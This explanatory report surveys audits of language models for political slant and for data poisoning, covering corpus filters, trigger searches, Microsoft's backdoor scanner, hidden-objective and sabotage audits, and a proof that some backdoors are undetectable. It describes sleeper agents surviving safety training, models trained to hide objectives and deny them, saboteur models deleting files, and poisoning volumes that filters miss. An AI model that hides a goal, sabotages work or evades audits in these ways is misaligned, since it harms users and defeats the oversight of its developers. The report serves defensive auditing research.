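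The tester doesn't have to decide what should happen to the dam. But the test measures how readily a model helps each side, and a model that writes equally good essays for both may still favour one when answering a neutral question. Equal treatment of Democrats and Republicans also reveals little about how a model treats Taiwan or Ukraine. A developer that writes the test can train its models to do well on it, so outsiders need to repeat the test with new topics.

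### Rating leaders and countries

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues tested models from three countries: DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and Mistral. In March 2025 they asked the models to rate Macron, Zelensky, Putin, Trump, Biden and Xi on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They also asked for ratings of countries.

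They distinguished absolute bias, which compares one model's ratings of different leaders, from relative bias, which compares different models' ratings of the same leader. DeepSeek favoured Macron by the first measure, rating him above Xi, but favoured Xi by the second, rating him significantly higher than the three Western models did. Models did not consistently favour their home countries. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, and DeepSeek gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of any country.

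The researchers collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses from each model. Repeating a question that often gives a precise average but does not show whether the rating would change if the question were worded differently. People also rarely ask a model for a rating on a five-point scale, and such a rating may not predict what the model would write about Xi in a school essay.

A second experiment tested whether a favourable view of a leader makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods. Chang and colleagues assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o a rating of each leader, then asked how much they agreed with one flattering and one hostile false statement about that leader. A higher assigned rating led to more agreement with the flattering statements, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. This may only mean that the models kept to their assigned role, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's own higher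 rating of Xi makes it more likely to accept falsehoods about him.

Some models also display their reasoning before they answer. While rating Xi, DeepSeek wrote that it should acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Its final answer expressed firm support for his leadership. The researchers regard such passages as evidence of explicit rules set by the developer. The passage does show that the model associated the subject with caution, but it could have learned this from examples in its training data rather than from a written rule.

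### A political choice in a recipe

Models may behave differently when nobody asks for their opinion. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes without naming the target language. A request in Ukrainian, for instance, might ask for a translation into the language of "the aggressor". The other terms were "enemy", "coloniser" and, as a neutral comparison, "neighbour". The researchers wrote requests in 17 languages and used either a national dish or plain pancakes, which gave 196 combinations. With ten repetitions for each of the eight models, they collected

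196 × 8 × 10 = 15,680 responses.

Most models guessed a language instead of asking which one the user meant. All eight chose Russian for at least some requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and Arabic for some requests in Hebrew. Russian was the most common choice overall. No model defaulted to the language of its developer's country.

The four Chinese models made similar choices, and for most of the terms they linked far more pairs of languages than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. But the models did not divide strictly by country. Google's Gemini translated about as freely as the Chinese models, and when GPT-5 did translate, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American models. The paper's abstract describes Chinese models as resolving conflicts "silently", but in its detailed results, three of the four were among the models that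 most often explained their choice.

These choices are hard to interpret. A model that translates a Ukrainian request into Russian may only have predicted what the user meant, which requires no opinion about the war. The researchers warn against inferring a political position from the language a model chose. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the ten repetitions provide little more information than one. The study is better evidence that a single word can change how a model handles an ordinary task than that Chinese or American models favor particular sides.

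### Comparing two models' internal features

All these tests can find only what their designers thought to ask about. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests written by people and presents an alternative based on a model's internal activity. The underlying paper, Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

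They first ran the same text, half from the web and half from chatbot conversations, through both models. For each of 100 million matched positions in the text, they recorded the activity in each model's middle layer as a long list of numbers.

Next, they trained a crosscoder, a separate small network that breaks this activity down into 131,072 features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable topic or behaviour, and only about 200 are active at a time. An ordinary crosscoder uses the same features to reconstruct both models' activity, so it tends to learn features that they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model:

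Llama's activity ≈ shared features + Llama-only features

Qwen's activity ≈ shared features + Qwen-only features

The sum weights each feature by how active it is. A Qwen-only feature can't help reconstruct Llama's activity, so training doesn't push it to become a shared feature.

The researchers then had a language model describe each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and searched the descriptions for anything concerning. Finally, they steered the models by artificially strengthening or suppressing individual features during text generation to see whether the answers changed.

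One Qwen-only feature controlled what the researchers called CCP alignment. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations of Chinese "debt trap" diplomacy. When they strengthened a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism, a balanced answer became an assertion of American superiority.

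Three further checks supported these interpretations.

- The researchers trained a direct mathematical translation between the two models' activity, without using the crosscoder, and moved each feature into the other model. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted this from 6 to get an exclusivity score. All the political features scored 5, the maximum.
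- They steered the two main features on 30 prompts each. Both had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other.
- They steered the same features on questions about other countries. The answers still turned to the CCP or to the United States, so the features did not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

The evidence of bias in ordinary use is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Suppressing Qwen's feature changed its normal answers, so the feature was already affecting them. Llama's answer was balanced until the researchers strengthened its feature, and suppressing the feature produced nothing they could interpret. The experiment shows that Llama can write in an exceptionalist way, but not how often it does.

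The method also depends partly on chance. The main CCP feature appeared every time the researchers trained a crosscoder, while the American one appeared in four of five runs and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests. Earlier work had also led them to expect political features. A better example of an unexpected discovery was a feature that made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text, which they found by comparing it with a small DeepSeek model.

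That comparison also found a CCP feature in the DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The researchers present this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the DeepSeek model was built from a Qwen model, so the two results are not fully independent.

This method requires both models' parameters, so outsiders cannot use it to test closed models such as Claude or GPT. It also finds only differences between models. A bias that Llama and Qwen had both learned would probably be among their shared features, and an auditor would miss it. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a way to compare models by their answers alone. An AI agent questions both models, looks for differences in behaviour and then tests whether they are real.

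### Insecure code for sensitive customers

Political bias can also affect nonpolitical tasks such as coding. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested a DeepSeek model on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added irrelevant details about the customer to the model's instructions, such as that the customer was a bank or was run by Uyghurs. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, producing 30,250 responses. Another AI model graded the security of the code.

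Without any added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a site about law and security, gives 16% for a Western open model. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or

8.2 / 19 ≈ 43%,

which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

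The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, a standard test gives p ≈ 0.03. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce about six differences with p ≤ 0.05. The instructions also mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system, and CrowdStrike does not report the rate for an industrial control system with no stated location.

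The grading adds uncertainty. A human checked 85 of the AI grader's decisions and found 91% of them correct. The 9% error rate is larger than the 8.2-point difference, so the result depends on the grader making the same kinds of errors with and without the sensitive words. The consistent pattern across several sensitive groups is more convincing than any single rate.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training on one narrow behaviour has harmful effects elsewhere. Training the model to follow CCP values may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, which may then have affected its code. Further tests could help distinguish this from other possible explanations.

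| Possible cause | What an auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Negative associations from political training | Suppressing a CCP feature makes the code more secure |
| Deliberate sabotage | The same exploitable flaws recur across different tasks |
| Partial refusal | Flaws are most common where refusals are, and the reasoning shows reluctance |
| Any unusual detail distracts the model | Invented groups and places have the same effect |
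| A biased grader | The difference disappears when the grader can't see who the customer is |

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. That model did not share R1's pretraining, so it probably acquired the behaviour from those responses. This shows how the effect can spread to another model, but not how R1 acquired it.

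To find the problem, an auditor has to combine ordinary tasks with sensitive subjects and compare the quality of the work. A test confined to political questions would miss it because it includes no coding tasks, as would ordinary coding benchmarks, which rarely mention Uyghurs or Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 did well on CrowdStrike's tasks when the instructions contained no added details.

CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model produced a working site with a sign-up page and an administration panel, but left out the checks that would have kept strangers out of the panel. A customer who tried the sign-up page could easily have missed this flaw. DeepSeek-R1's websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but far less severe ones.

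### Who decides what an unbiased answer is?

Testers have to choose a standard for judging political answers, whereas insecure code is a fault by any standard. CAISI is an American government body whose instructions include assessing foreign influence in "adversary" AI systems. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This doesn't make its measurements wrong, but a test made up of CCP narratives can't detect a slant towards the American government's view, so the American models' low scores don't show that they are neutral.

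One response is to test only claims that evidence can settle. Chang and colleagues included the false story that China's army had put Xi under house arrest, which an American and a Chinese auditor could both check. Lin and Sadeghi list the statement that Taiwan is part of China as a pro-Beijing falsehood, but that dispute is partly about law and sovereignty. An auditor could instead ask whether the government in Beijing administers Taiwan, which has a factual answer. This approach can't detect bias in a model's selection of true facts.

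Another response is to abandon a neutral standard and report only how models differ. Relative bias is designed to do this, and comparing internal features works the same way. But the models used for comparison may be slanted themselves. Gorovaia and colleagues cite several studies, including Pacheco et al. (2026), as evidence that models lean too far towards Western opinions. If so, a model could score as biased merely because it differs from the comparison models.

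A third approach checks for symmetry. Bladon and Bent swapped the two countries in each dispute, and tests of even-handedness swap the two sides of an argument. Both methods work without a known correct answer, but they assume that the two sides deserve the same treatment. If the Veldon Dam failed its inspection, a chatbot that gives equal weight to the claim that it passed is wrong.

No single standard suits every question. An auditor can judge answers on factual claims against the evidence, judge answers on disputes about values by whether the model treats opposing sides alike, and state which standard applies to each question. Publishing the questions and all the answers would also let people who reject the auditor's standard score the answers by their own.

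### What an audit could report today

An auditor should first test the exact model that people will use, even if the model it was built from has already been tested, because a slant may or may not pass from one to the other. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a second model, trained from it, that acknowledged the evidence. However, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official Chinese line.

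With current methods, an auditor could report the following about a model.

| Finding | Evidence needed | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats particular false narratives at a measured rate | Published questions in several languages, with refusals counted separately | Its behaviour on other topics |
| It rates or describes a country more favourably than named rival models do | The same questions put to every model, in varied wording | Which model is closest to neutral |
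| It does worse work for certain groups | Ordinary tasks with only the customer's identity changed | Effects on groups the auditor left out |
| It has an internal feature that produces a political slant | The model's parameters, steering tests and repeated training of the crosscoder | How the feature arose, and whether anyone intended it |

The third finding requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, an auditor needs roughly

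7.84 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

responses with the sensitive detail and another 410 without it. An auditor who tested 120 different details, and tightened the threshold to avoid false alarms, would need about 1,000 responses for each. Running every task with every detail is expensive, but an AI grader makes it feasible as long as people check a sample of its decisions.

The auditor should also state how much bias the test could have missed. If a model shows no bias in n independent answers, the true rate of biased answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, a model that shows no bias in 300 answers could still give a biased answer one time in a hundred. This limit applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

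## Searching for poisoned text and hidden triggers

Three hundred harmless answers reveal almost nothing about a backdoor, because none of the 300 questions is likely to contain the trigger. If a fraction q of an auditor's questions contain it by chance, the probability of hitting it at least once in n questions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger turns up in one question in a billion, a test of a million questions has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Most benchmarks have far fewer questions, which helps explain why benchmark scores did not expose the poisoned command-line agents.

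Safety training may not help either. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears, and then tried to make them safe. Standard safety training left the backdoors in place, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them, made the backdoors harder to detect. The model had probably learned to ignore phrases that only resembled the trigger, and its reactions to those phrases had been the testers' best clue.

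An auditor who can't provoke the behaviour has to look for other evidence, such as the poisoned documents or the traces they leave in the model.

### Screening text before training

Suppose a corpus contains two billion clean pages and 250 poisoned ones, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean pages. That produces

2,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000,000 false alarms.

Even if the filter catches all 250 poisoned pages, only about one flag in 8,000 is correct. A person who spent a minute on each flagged page would need about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most one clean page in eight million.

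A second filter with the same error rate would cut the two million false alarms to 2,000, but only if its errors were independent of the first filter's. Different filters often flag the same harmless pages.

A developer who only wants a safer model can delete all two million flagged pages without reading them. This would remove 0.1% of its text, though the losses might fall mainly on small languages and specialised subjects. The filter's usefulness then depends on how much of the poison it removes. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents did not reliably plant a backdoor, so a filter that removed 60% of the poison might have prevented the backdoor. An attacker who expected such a filter could publish 625 documents so that 250 got through. False alarms are a much bigger problem for someone trying to establish whether an attack took place.

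The filter can also only catch poisoned text that looks unusual. Pages of random tokens stand out, but a well-written article falsely claiming that the Veldon Dam passed its inspection looks like any other local news.

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms in *Insider Training*, a 2025 study from LASR Labs, a London research programme on AI risks. They imagined a developer post-training Google's Gemma 3 12B to give shorter answers, unaware that an insider is also training it to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The researchers tried three filters. One used an AI model to look for suspicious themes, one looked for unusually common words, and one looked for samples that differed in meaning from clean reference data.

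The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each filter caught, with the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged in brackets.

| Poisoned dataset | AI judge | Unusual words | Unusual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys, 25% poison | 19% (0%) | 32% (1%) | 68% (1%) |
| UK, 25% poison written for the attack | 7% (3%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (0%) |
| UK, 50% poison chosen from existing prompts | 23% (16%) | 6% (3%) | 11% (0%) |

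On two other datasets, which contained only poisoned samples, the filters caught between 2% and 16% of the samples. No filter was consistently best. The filter that caught 68% of the turkey samples caught only 6% of one set of UK samples, perhaps because ordinary training data mentions the UK about 20 times as often as turkeys, so extra mentions stand out less. In the two UK datasets in the table, filtering weakened the planted preference no more than randomly deleting a tenth of the samples did.

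The false-alarm rates were also unreliable. The word filter was set to flag 10% of clean text, but it flagged 77.6% of a clean dataset of harmful requests, which developers use to teach models to refuse. The filter had learned what one kind of clean data looks like, so it flagged another kind. A web corpus contains many kinds of text, and a developer would have to check the error rate on each.

These results all come from small post-training datasets in which at least a quarter of the samples were poisoned. If the best result in the table carried over to the web example, the filter would catch 170 of the 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flag 20 million clean ones.

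In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that some poisoned post-training data can survive every data-level filter they tried, although audits of the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong.

### The size of the search

If the poison gets through, an auditor could try to find the trigger in the finished model. Suppose it consists of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 200,000. The number of possible triggers is

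200,000³ = 8 × 10¹⁵.

A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 250 years. Five-token triggers have 3.2 × 10²⁶ possibilities. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy for gibberish and much harder for a subtle flaw in a program.

Backdoors often need a less exact trigger than this calculation assumes. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of a trigger on a small Gemma model, a single token set off the planted behaviour about half the time. An auditor of that model could try each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. But other models responded much less to partial triggers, and Souly and colleagues found that near misses almost stopped working after further training on clean data. A backdoor planted early in pretraining and followed by a lot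 of clean text may therefore need a fairly exact trigger by the time anyone can test it.

Knowing the planted behaviour narrows the search for its trigger, but not always enough to find it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the behaviour and that the trigger was a meaningful condition, such as a particular year, rather than an arbitrary string. Their methods, which used the model's internal activity to work backwards from the behaviour, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

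### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of the search by getting the model to output the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers' poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, and a poisoned model often reproduces a training example, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
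2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring, a technique borrowed from the search for patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step adds up three signals, each with its own weight:

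score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × normal answer.

Attention here measures how strongly the tokens of the ordinary prompt attend to the candidate trigger. In the poisoned models, this attention was low because the trigger's tokens interacted mostly with one another. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. It equals −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain what comes next. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy towards zero. The last term is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given, which falls when the trigger makes the model answer differently. A real trigger should therefore score low on all three.

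The researchers trained 45 poisoned models and downloaded two that other people had made. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Repeats a hostile sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | Repeats a hostile sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Repeats a hostile sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeats a hostile sentence | 10 of 12 |
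| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Repeats a hostile sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Repeats a hostile sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Writes insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Writes insecure code | 2 of 3 |

Overall, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

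False alarms would matter if someone scanned a large public collection of models. If 10 of 10,000 models were poisoned, a scanner that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would raise about 500 false alarms. These would be easier to check than false alarms from a text filter, because each comes with a candidate trigger that a person can test.

The scanner missed five of the models that gave a fixed reply. In two Llama models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, the third step ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger that produced it.

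### What the scanner might miss

The scanner needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and should be only one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect trouble with triggers that vary or depend on context, and with attackers who train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

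The search for memorised text needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The final test does need some, although the researchers describe the method as needing none. They checked for a fixed reply by measuring whether the answers to unrelated questions became alike, and for insecure code by running a program that finds security flaws. They also weighted the signals in the third step differently for the two behaviours. A backdoor that made a chatbot say the Veldon Dam was structurally sound would pass both checks, because the chatbot's answers to other questions would still differ from one another and contain no code. An auditor would have to anticipate each kind of harm and design a separate test for it.

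The amount of poison is probably the biggest difference between these tests and an attack through the web. Half of the examples in the fine-tuning sets were poisoned (roughly 1,300 for the hostile sentence), and the models saw them at the end of training. In the 250-document experiment, poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Nobody has shown that a model memorises such a small share well enough for the scanner's first step to work.

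Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of it. The trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples for these models. It was a type of message, not a fixed string, which may have made it harder to reproduce word for word.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns everything except the backdoor. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and add up the differences between their activity in every layer:

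difference = Σ ‖activity of the imitation − activity of the suspect‖.

A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the imitation never learned. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On one version of this measure, messages that met the condition scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7. The near-miss score is more relevant because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have near misses to work with. For a backdoor that made the model turn romantic when a user was in distress, near misses scored only 0.9.

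The method should therefore work best on triggers with a recognisable subject, because a random string has no related topics that a tester might try by chance. The researchers also manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

A defender could also watch for the moment a trigger takes effect instead of trying to find it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes of internal activity that recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes, but they tested the probes only on models with deliberately planted backdoors.

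### A model with a hidden objective

Audits for hidden behaviours other than backdoors give some idea of how well people search when they know only that something might be wrong. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective was to score well with reward models, the systems that rate answers during training, by exploiting flaws in their ratings, even when users would not want the result. Anthropic also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

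Three teams could examine the model's parameters and search its training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mix of interpretability tools, unusual prompts and data searches. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic therefore gave the task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often because it got stuck on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used the same exercise while developing them.

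*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in all.

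An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model prompts the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
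| A second model writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Making the target's internal activity more "honest" | 22.3% |

The best tools all used the model's text rather than its internal activity. The "honesty" tool made results worse because models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Tools could also fail because the agent did not use them. In two thirds of the attempts where it had a basic tool for continuing plain text, the agent ignored the tool.

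A model's training mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination, which was models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. For this second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

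This might be good news for anyone looking for poison from the web, which usually arrives as documents. But Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on 40,000 documents per behaviour, and a few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus may leave much less for an auditor to find.

One of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But when a second model prompted the target to write users' messages, the target invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with weaker training against confession. Microsoft's scanner also gets a model to reproduce the kind of input it saw in training. None of the 14 behaviours depends on a secret string, so success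 on *AuditBench* doesn't show that an auditor could find one.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

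The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged each incriminating conversation, but its averages and summaries obscured them because the harmless models also misbehaved fairly often. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. A backdoor with a rare trigger might not appear in any of 2,100 conversations.

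### How much access to training data mattered

The 2025 exercise suggests that access to the training data matters, but it can't show how much, because the team that failed lacked both the data and the parameters and may also have been less lucky. The AI agents provide a little more evidence, since Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to their success. *AuditBench* doesn't settle the matter because none of its 13 sets of tools included the training data.

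Access to the training data is of limited use for finding a backdoor unless the auditor has some idea of what to look for. Searching two billion pages for "something suspicious" runs into the problem of false alarms again. If Microsoft's scanner suggests ten candidate triggers, however, the auditor can search the corpus for each one. Finding the same meaningless string on 250 pages across unrelated sites would be strong evidence of an attack, and the auditor might also learn from those pages what the string is supposed to do. An ordinary trigger, such as a folder name, would be harder to confirm because it also appears on harmless pages.

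Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that developers keep a tamper-proof record of everything they train on. Forethought, a research organisation, mainly worries about insiders and hackers who could make a future model secretly loyal to somebody. It regards loyalties that only a password activates as "very hard for audits to catch", and expects audits of finished models to become inadequate eventually without such a record. It presents these views as tentative. With a complete record, a developer who discovered a trigger could trace the pages it came from and exclude them from the next model's training data, though the record would not stop anyone from posting poisoned text online.

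### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that no practical test will find. The paper considers a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, such as a bank's system for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

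Their general construction relies on digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a component to the classifier that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original classifier.

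To find an input on which the two versions differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. For every tester with a realistic amount of computing power, therefore,

|P(tester reports a backdoor in the altered model) − P(tester reports a backdoor in the honest model)| ≤ ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the key gets longer. The result holds if secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. Seeing one input that activates the backdoor doesn't help a tester make another, so there is no single trigger to reconstruct.

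This proof applies to testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who could read the parameters might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a much simpler type of model, which relies on a layer of random numbers. A dishonest trainer can choose those numbers so that the model contains a backdoor but looks normal even to a tester who has all its parameters and training data. That proof assumes that a particular cryptographic problem is too hard to solve, and it does not cover large language models.

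In both constructions, the attacker trains the model or alters it directly. Someone who posts text online has far less control. Hu and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker with no access to the model's architecture, the rest of the training data or the computers that ran the training. Such an attacker cannot install a component that checks signatures. The model would have to learn the check from web pages, and the theorem is not evidence that it could.

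Backdoors that models learn from examples have also left traces that the proofs rule out for constructed backdoors. Models have reproduced poisoned examples and responded to parts of a trigger, and the poisoned pages remain in the corpus. The theorem therefore doesn't show that searching for a backdoor planted through the web is hopeless, though these traces don't guarantee that an auditor will find one.

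It applies more directly to an insider, or to a stranger who offers an altered copy of an open-weight model. No amount of questioning could prove such a copy safe. Comparing its cryptographic hash with the original developer's would expose the alteration, but not a backdoor already in the original.

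## Poisoning as a weapon of states, and the official response

Some security writers see data poisoning as a weapon for states because backdoors are so hard to rule out. They argue that poisoning is cheap, reaches many systems at once, and has lasting effects, and that the attacker can aim it and deny responsibility. Some evidence supports each claim, but it comes from different kinds of attack, and the cheapest attacks are usually the hardest to aim.

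In the broadest version of the argument, Hershkovitz says that poisoners, unlike most hackers, may not need access to a protected system, because developers collect the false text themselves. He concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability".

Hershkovitz's four main cases give only limited support to the idea that data poisoning is a weapon of states. In 2016, members of the public changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Tay chatbot by talking to it. A 2018 study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model dealing with the blood thinner warfarin. He also cites manipulations of Wikipedia and the LAION image dataset, but Carlini and colleagues changed nothing on Wikipedia and poisoned only a private copy of LAION-400M. Only the Pravda network looks like a state campaign, and nearly all the evidence about it concerns web search.

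In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that American agencies should secretly corrupt the training data of military AI in countries such as China and Russia. The Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, published the article, but it gives Conti's personal views.

### Cheap to attempt, hard to rely on

Alber and colleagues estimate that 40,000 false medical articles cost under US$100 to produce. Hershkovitz and Conti both say that defenders spend far more to find and repair the damage.

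But the attacker also has to get the text into a particular model's training data. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* points out that this is difficult because large developers often curate their data. Older propaganda seems to have got in unevenly. Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce an RT article but nothing from the Doppelgänger campaign.

The number of documents can also become very large. Hu and colleagues used about half a million short documents to plant a command reliably in a software agent. The tools that Graf and colleagues tested kept about 4% of the comments planted on crawled pages. If the documents survived at the same rate, an attacker would have to plant

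500,000 / 0.04 = 12.5 million

of them, or about three and a half years of the Pravda network's output. A state could afford that, but millions of pages stating the same odd rule would be much easier to notice than 250.

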